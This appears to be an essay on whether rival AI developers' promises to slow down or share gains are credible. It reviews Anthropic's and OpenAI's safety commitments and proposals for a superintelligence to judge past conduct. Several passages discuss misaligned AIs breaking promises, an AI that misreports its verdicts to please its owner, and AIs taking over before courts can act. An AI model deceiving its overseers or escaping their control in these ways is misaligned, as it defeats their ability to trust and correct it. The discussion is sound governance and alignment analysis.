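The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how much of this evidence a company may produce. Under the policy, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on those reports, and at least 200 employees receive the company's risk reports in full. In a post about an earlier rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists the goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and having AI search them for worrying behaviour. Such records would give a superintelligence excellent evidence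 for its prediction.

A company's rules can also stay in place after an executive changes their mind. The chief executive and the official in charge of Anthropic's policy have to propose any amendment, and the board has to approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company then has to publish the new version and record what changed. An executive who had merely become less generous would therefore have to justify the change to many people. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

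A company can break a pledge even if everyone who made it intended to keep it, because their successors may vote to change it. No message from the time of the pledge would reveal that later decision.

Records of what a company's staff believed can also mislead a predictor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A predictor who had read only the warnings might have expected the company to act on them.

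### Promises to governments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. It looks for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

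The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model), where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 53% figure is a poor estimate of the chance that an AI company keeps its word. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them, and all 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Alice mainly needs to know whether the companies did anything they wouldn't have done anyway, and the study can't show that.

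The study does show that vague promises are hard to judge. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, partly because of wording such as "empowering trust and safety teams". If Bob's company promised to "share the benefits fairly", a superintelligence could know exactly what the company would have done and still have no definite answer about whether it would have complied.

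The companies made more demanding promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025, but the promise to hold back has proved less durable. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a larger change in 2026.

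The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Basu, it is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", and President Trump described it as "morally binding". The accord is too recent to have much of a record. Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun to work with evaluators who have employee-like access. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But a plan for the two companies to test each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*).

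### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its policy, which set out levels of safeguards that the company would need as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. In 2024, Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

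Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it will delay until it matches them.

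Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The capability thresholds were ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

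The new promise is closer than the old one to Leake's procedure because it depends on what rivals do. It also resembles FairBot's rule, but companies can't prove things about each other as two FairBots can. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of its conditions holds. If every company adopted the same rule, each might wait for the others to provide evidence first.

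Anthropic changed the promise before the promise required it to pause. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stops while less careful developers carry on, hadn't yet arisen but looked likely. So nobody found out whether it would have kept the original promise when doing so put it at a serious disadvantage. That should worry a predictor, since the company dropped the promise when that disadvantage began to look likely.

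But Anthropic later did roughly what its old rule might have demanded, without a binding rule. In April 2026, it added that it might pause in other circumstances too. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident, and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

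This is evidence that the people in charge care about the aim behind the rule. It is weaker evidence that they would make a sacrifice on the scale of Leake's, because six weeks is short and the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Anthropic also does less voluntarily than it wants the law to require of every developer. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days.

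Anthropic has kept smaller promises. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could defeat some of its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal didn't conflict with its commercial interests the way a long pause would.

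### Revising a commitment and breaking it

A company breaks a commitment if it acts against a rule still in force, but revises it if it changes the rule by the procedure it announced and tells people about the change. Whether Anthropic's change in February was a breach depends partly on what it had committed to.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues for revising the policy. The company could always amend it, and the text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that impression.

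A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

This was a revision under the written text. If the commenter's account is right, it also broke assurances that employees gave in conversation. A superintelligence with the company's records might find both the amendment clause and the assurances. It should give the clause more weight when predicting what the company will do, because the employees who gave the assurances didn't control the policy.

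To illustrate how far each kind of event should move a forecast, suppose a predictor starts out 60% confident that a company would keep a costly commitment.

| What the company does | Chance if it would keep a costly commitment | Chance if it would not | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly weakens an earlier commitment | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| Secretly breaks an earlier commitment | 5% | 40% | 16% |

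An honest company may have good reasons to revise a rule that turned out badly, but it has few good reasons to break one secretly. A secret breach should also lower the predictor's trust in everything else the company has put in writing, whereas after an open revision, the company's documents are still a good guide to what it currently intends.

The reasons for a revision also matter. Anthropic's explanation is mostly that it can't hold back while its competitors don't. Taken at face value, this makes Anthropic less likely to slow down alone, but it implies little about whether the company would share after winning, when it would have no competitors left to fear. A company that weakened a promise because its investors wanted more of the profits would be a much worse prospect for Alice.

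Frequent revision makes any long-range forecast less certain. Anthropic has amended its policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026. Some amendments tightened the policy and others loosened it. One that tightened it let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports. In May 2025, the month when it first activated its third level of safeguards, the company loosened the policy by narrowing the kinds of insider that the security rules for that level had to stop, on the grounds that those threats didn't warrant more. If companies weakened a quarter of their costly promises each year, about 24% would survive for five years.

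The timing of a revision to the pledge matters most to Alice. If Bob's company revises it openly during the race, she can stop relying on it and change her own plans. If the board waits until the company has won, she gets nothing, just as she would from a breach. The superintelligence should therefore count a revision made after winning as non-compliance, even if the company followed its own rules in making it.

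### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the closest thing to a real commitment procedure for a race. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race without time for safety, so it promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI first. The company would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

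Like Leake's procedure, this is a public rule that depends on a judgement about the rival. The main difference is that Leake asks the winner to give something up, whereas OpenAI promised that, if it was behind, it would stop competing while the race was still on. Alice could therefore see whether OpenAI had complied without using a superintelligence. The charter offers OpenAI no reward for stepping aside, apart from a safer world.

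Euronews (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside. They describe the company as a much larger force in the world than it used to be, and Altman writes that the way to resist the temptation of AGI is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has "the ring". This may be an indirect reason for dropping the clause, since helping one project finish first would concentrate power, but it isn't an explicit one. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact, so the company had neither openly withdrawn the promise nor clearly kept it.

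Someone trying to predict whether OpenAI would honour the clause would need to know at least the following:

- **Whether the company still considers it binding.** OpenAI's other founding language hasn't lasted. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the company eventually removed the word "safely".
- **Who would decide that a rival had met the condition.** *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's governance, counts only two of the 11 directors of its controlling nonprofit who don't also sit on the for-profit's board. One of them is Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper that introduced FairBot.
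- **Which rivals those people regard as safe and well-intentioned.** The obvious candidate is Anthropic, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes the relationship as a bitter battle. Another commenter on Leake's post suspects that some people would rather gamble on total defeat than contribute to an enemy's success.
- **What "assisting" involves.** Lending a few safety researchers would cost OpenAI far less than handing over its data centres.
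- **Whether investors and staff would go along with it.** Employees who disagreed could leave for a third company that was still racing.
- **Whether the law would allow it.** Four consumers are already suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. An agreement to stop competing altogether would be an even easier target.

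The wording also lets OpenAI carry on without technically breaking its promise. It could deny that the rival was close, or claim to be closer itself. It could question the rival's commitment to safety, perhaps by citing the coalition that, Nolan reports, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Or it could open negotiations and fail to reach an agreement. As with the conditional promises on the game show, the company could later say that the condition wasn't met.

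A predictor should probably put the chance that OpenAI would stop competing with Anthropic well below one in five, even if Anthropic were clearly about to succeed. OpenAI might be more likely to honor the clause if the rival were a small nonprofit laboratory that its directors admired, but such a laboratory is very unlikely to be in the lead.

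## Deciding whether to rely on the prediction before a superintelligence exists

Bob has to decide whether to slow down long before a superintelligence can judge him, so his restraint during the race depends on how accurate he expects its prediction to be. If he slows down because he expects an accurate prediction, the race slows even if the prediction later turns out to be no better than chance.

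In the earlier example, the developer values a share of the universe at its square root, and a lone racer has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If the judge would catch him, racing gives him an expected utility of 0.64. Complying gives him 0.707 if the scheme works perfectly, but only 0.5 if it fails and the winner keeps everything. He should comply only if he is more than 68% confident that the scheme will work. If he expects even a working judge to recognise only nine in ten honest developers, he needs to be about 75% confident.

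Bob would need a lot of confidence in a machine that nobody has built and that his rival, Alice, will own. Alice might never ask it about Bob, or she might ignore a favourable answer because she would then have to give up half of the universe.

### Soares's argument about sensitivity

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued against relying on similar deals. He argues that agents who follow logical decision theory cooperate with one another only when it gets them more of what they want, so their cooperation is no reason to hope that a misaligned superintelligence would leave humanity a few stars. For example, if someone fills both boxes in Newcomb's problem without predicting anything, such an agent takes both.

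In his main example, people have locked up an AI that wants only to make paperclips. They offer to release it if it promises them half of the universe. They study its code, don't fully understand it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep its promise. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than what they expect from the next AI, so they let it out.

Soares points out that people would have made the same guess about an AI that planned to keep everything. That AI would be released just as often and end up with twice as many paperclips, so the AI has no reason to give away half. By the same reasoning as the earlier threshold formula, giving away half benefits the AI only if people are more than twice as likely to release an AI that would do so as one that wouldn't.

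A particular AI has a reason to keep its commitment only if people can tell from its code what it will do, and would keep it confined if it were going to break the commitment. It isn't enough for people to approve of trustworthy AIs more often on average, because once the AI is superintelligent, it can examine how they decided and tell whether they were guessing.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with used cars. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so buying makes sense if you are more than 80% sure that the car works. Suppose nine in ten cars on the lot work, so you decide to buy without looking. If the salesmen can tell that you know nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones, and your chance of getting a working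 car will no longer be nine in ten.

The same salesmen may be honest with a mechanic. Other buyers need to learn to tell good cars from bad ones, because the salesmen's promises don't help them, and neither does telling themselves that they have no other way to get a car.

### What carries over to Alice and Bob

Both arguments are about people judging an AI that will become much more intelligent than they are. In Leake's proposal, a superintelligence judges a person, so the judge has the expertise to make the assessment. This is the proposal's main advantage over the deals that Soares criticises.

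Bob slows down in exchange for Alice's promise to share the gains if she wins. He has to do this before a superintelligence can check her promise, so he can only guess whether she would keep it. If he would make the same guess whether or not she planned to share, she doesn't need to be honest to get him to slow down. The superintelligence that would check her promise is Bob's, and it will exist only if he wins, when he no longer needs her to keep it.

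Under Leake's shortest instruction, Alice's superintelligence would also have no reason to pay Bob if he would have slowed down no matter what Alice was like. Similarly, it might see no reason to reward him if he would have shared with anybody.

Soares's argument applies fully to Alice and her own AI. She is a human deciding whether to trust a mind she can't read, and if it is misaligned, its verdict on Bob is worthless. The AI could offer her tools for checking its honesty, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people couldn't tell whether those tools worked. The failure might also be subtle, since an AI that had learned to please Alice could tell her that Bob would have kept every commitment, and nobody could ever prove it wrong.

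Soares also argues that anyone who could verify that an AI would keep a bargain could probably build an aligned AI instead, and wouldn't need the bargain. That argument doesn't apply to a bargain between rival developers, because even if Alice and Bob could both align an AI perfectly, they would still want different things from it.

A person also has a better chance of guessing correctly when the guess is about another human. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, suggests that people might be better at making credible promises than separately trained AIs, because humans share an evolutionary history and adapted to living in groups. People also sometimes keep promises out of honour when doing so no longer benefits them. Bob might share for that reason, without thinking about verdicts.

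But honour is least reliable when one side has become much stronger. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. It also notes that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Bob might come to see his pledge that way after a few years of advice from a superintelligence.

Finally, Alice has to work out during the race, without a superintelligence's help, whether Bob expects to be judged. If he doesn't, she will be slowing down alone. Each developer's choice depends on what they expect of the other, so doubt about this can cause the race they both fear.

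### Binding agreements made while the winner is unknown

If Alice and Bob could sign an enforceable agreement to share, nobody would have to work out later what the loser would have done. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for such agreements, mainly between the United States and China. As with insurance, the parties have to sign before they know the outcome, because a country that has already won has little reason to share.

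In Forethought's example, each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The value of *r* units is then log₁₀ *r*, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The gamble is worth

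0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 10², or 100, units would also be worth 2. An equal split gives each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The gains shrink as one side becomes more likely to win. If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p* to it, so it will accept any guaranteed amount above 10⁴ᵖ units. The last column of the table shows what remains after each side gets the least it would accept.

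| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble until the leader's chance of winning passes about 92%. Forethought also proves that, on average, the amount left to bargain over can only fall as the two sides learn more about who will win.

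The logarithmic scale does much of the work here. If Bob values a share of the universe at its square root, an even chance of getting everything is worth a guaranteed quarter to him. If he values it in proportion to its size, the gamble is worth a guaranteed half, and he gains nothing from an equal split. (The calculation leaves out the possibility that racing kills everyone, which would be another reason to sign.)

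The main weakness is enforcement. A country that is confident of winning has a strong reason to break the agreement, and it no longer has to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so that neither could win with a single betrayal, as arms-control treaties tried to ensure. They could also agree on terms for only twenty years at a time, install AI systems that would punish their own side for cheating, or jointly build an enforcer. But the technology for breaking away might be easy to develop in secret, and most of these methods are untested. Forethought is unsure whether they would work, though more hopeful than not.

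An agreement can be worth signing even if it might fail. Suppose that failure would leave the honest country with only 1 unit and give the other side the rest. The equal split is worth 3.7 on the logarithmic scale and the gamble is worth 2, so the honest country should sign if it thinks the agreement has more than a 54% chance of holding. It still has to predict whether the locks and inspections will work, but engineers can test those in advance, whereas they can't test Bob's character after victory.

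Companies would face legal problems as well. Courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. They may also be unable to enforce anything against a company that controls a superintelligence.

Alice and Bob could instead agree to share ownership of the judge. Leskelä describes an arbitrator that several parties build together to verify their commitments, so that none of them can secretly bias it. AI companies could start coordinating on this now. Shared ownership would remove Bob's worry that the judge works for Alice, but the judge might still be unable to read minds, since Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence guarantees that ability. Humans have vastly larger brains than a nematode worm, yet after researchers had mapped the connections between its 302 neurons, they still understood little about how those neurons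 worked. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on each party's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, as Alice's superintelligence would with Bob.

### Showing restraint before winning

A country that expects to win could try to prove in advance that it wouldn't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't start a war while they still can.

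Patell and Guest explain why good behaviour today is weak evidence. A penalty that seems large now may look trivial to a country with overwhelming power. The people in charge may also change, or their aims may change once they have that power. Both problems apply to Bob, and burning money to show that he is serious would do little to solve them. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive country gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one, so it will make the same sacrifice and wait for its chance. Similarly, in the square-root example, a faker whom everyone trusts expects 0.854 and a trusted sharer expects 0.707, so the faker would give up more to be trusted.

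A penalty that falls only on promise-breakers is more useful, if it is large enough. If Bob wins, keeping everything instead of half is worth 0.293 to him, or about 29% of the value he places on the whole universe, so the penalty has to be worse for him than losing that much. No fine or loss of reputation comes close. Patell and Guest suggest that the leading country could keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if the leader broke its word. But by then the leader might not need those chips, or might be strong enough to take them back.

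The leader could also try to make betrayal impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Rivals would then have to verify that all the systems they know about refuse, and that there are no secret ones. The refusal would also have to carry over to any successors those systems helped build. Bob would face the same difficulties if he gave his AI an instruction to share that no one could remove.

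Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where adversaries are unsure who will win or what the winner would want. Restraint then only has to reduce their fear enough that they don't attack. Similarly, Alice only has to raise Bob's confidence that the scheme will work past 68%. If he is already 60% confident, a modest but believable step might be enough.

### Promises addressed to AIs

Other proposals try to make human promises believable to an AI. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, imagines a company that wants to pay a possibly misaligned AI for safe and useful work. The AI can't sign a contract because it isn't a legal person, so the company would sign contracts with people the AI trusts, agreeing to pay them if the AI behaved well. Those people would promise beforehand to spend the money as the AI wished.

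A court could make the company pay, but it couldn't make those people keep their promise to the AI. Nardo says in the comments that most of the credibility would probably come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not from the law. The arrangement therefore still depends on judging character, but unlike Alice, who can't choose her rival, the AI can choose people with a good record.

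Commenters also object that the company could fake the contracts, since it controls what the AI sees, and that an AI might take over before a court settled a dispute. They add that a sufficiently advanced AI might gain far more by breaking the deal than anyone could offer it for keeping it, although Nardo has in mind AIs that can't yet take over. One commenter suggests giving the money to an escrow agent so that the people the AI trusts aren't tempted to keep it.

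Alice and Bob could similarly put some of their shares in each other's companies into a trust. That might work while courts still had power over both companies. It would insure each of them against losing a commercial race, but it couldn't make the winner hand over half of the universe.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) addresses the problem of faking. Under the draft, an imaginary company called MAGMA promises not to lie to its AIs in any text between two designated markers, apart from a few stated exceptions. Only designated staff may use the markers. The company logs every use, a compliance officer reviews the logs each quarter, and whistleblowers are protected. MAGMA also intends to compensate AIs that are harmed by helping it. An AI could still suspect that the whole policy was fake, because MAGMA chooses what the AI reads.

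Such a policy could help Alice after she won. Companies routinely test AIs with invented situations, so her superintelligence might suspect that her instruction to share was another test. A long record of telling the truth between the markers would give it a reason to believe her. The policy would help less in predicting what Bob would have done. If he had told his own AIs between the markers that he intended to share, Alice's superintelligence could be fairly sure he was sincere, but not that he would have followed through.

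### Audits and whistleblowers

The commenter who complained that Leake's post dismisses deception in a line or two thinks ordinary regulation is much more likely to work, and suggests measures such as whistleblower protection, licences, enforceable charters and mandatory outside safety evaluations. These measures can expose a cheat while Alice still has time to respond, and they don't require either developer to believe anything about a future superintelligence.

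An audit may not have to be very reliable to deter a developer from racing. In the first invented example of the race, Bob's payoff is 0.35 if both developers slow down and 0.40 if he races alone. If auditors catch him early and Alice then races too, his payoff falls to 0.20. He should therefore slow down if he thinks they have more than a 25% chance of catching him in time. Alice's threat to respond is believable because, once Bob is racing, she gets 0.20 if she races too and only 0.10 if she holds back. By contrast, if Bob values half the universe exactly half as much as the whole, even a perfect verdict from a superintelligence wouldn't stop him from racing.

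*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls evaluators embedded in AI companies the key step for verifying commitments about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. One company can let them in without waiting for others. Limits on the speed of progress require companies to coordinate, which may need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the September White House accord creates no legally binding rules.

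Auditors can miss a secret project, or find it too late for Alice to catch up. They also can't observe what Bob would do after winning. A whistleblower could reveal that he was already planning to keep everything, but not that he would change his mind later. Audits are therefore much better for checking the promise to slow down than the promise to share. Checking the promise to slow down may be enough, since in the first example both developers do better by slowing down together than by racing, even if the winner shares nothing.

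### Checks for a plan that relies on a future verdict

Some questions about such a plan are much easier to answer than others, and a bad answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary. The questions below are for Alice, who is deciding whether to slow down. As before, Bob values a share of the universe at the square root of that share, and a lone racer has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

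1. **Would Bob slow down without the verdict?** If he would, Alice doesn't need to predict what he would do after winning. In this example he wouldn't, but Alice should still find out whether audits or a binding agreement could change his mind before she relies on anything more speculative.

2. **Would a perfect verdict change his choice?** It would, but only narrowly. If a lone racer had only a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, even a perfect verdict would fail and Alice could abandon the plan here.

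3. **Does Bob believe in the verdict now?** He has to be at least 68% confident that the scheme will work. Alice can ask whether he knows about the procedure, but what he does with his budget is better evidence than what he tells her. If he has never heard of it, she can explain it to him.

4. **Would Alice's own AI judge him honestly, and would she act on the answer?** Bob has good reason to doubt both. Alice can reassure him by writing the instruction to share now, letting outsiders test whether her AI follows it, and making it hard for herself to remove.

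5. **Will the evidence separate people who would share from people who wouldn't?** By the earlier thresholds, the judge has to approve more than 68% of honest developers, and fakers less than 59% as often. Alice and Bob can improve the odds by preserving their records and by taking steps that a faker would find costly.

6. **What happens if Alice is wrong about Bob?** By the figures in the first invented example, slowing down while he races cuts her chance of winning from 20% to 10%, although it also cuts the chance that everyone dies from 60% to 50%. She can limit her loss by slowing down in stages, and taking each new step only after auditors confirm that Bob has matched the last one.
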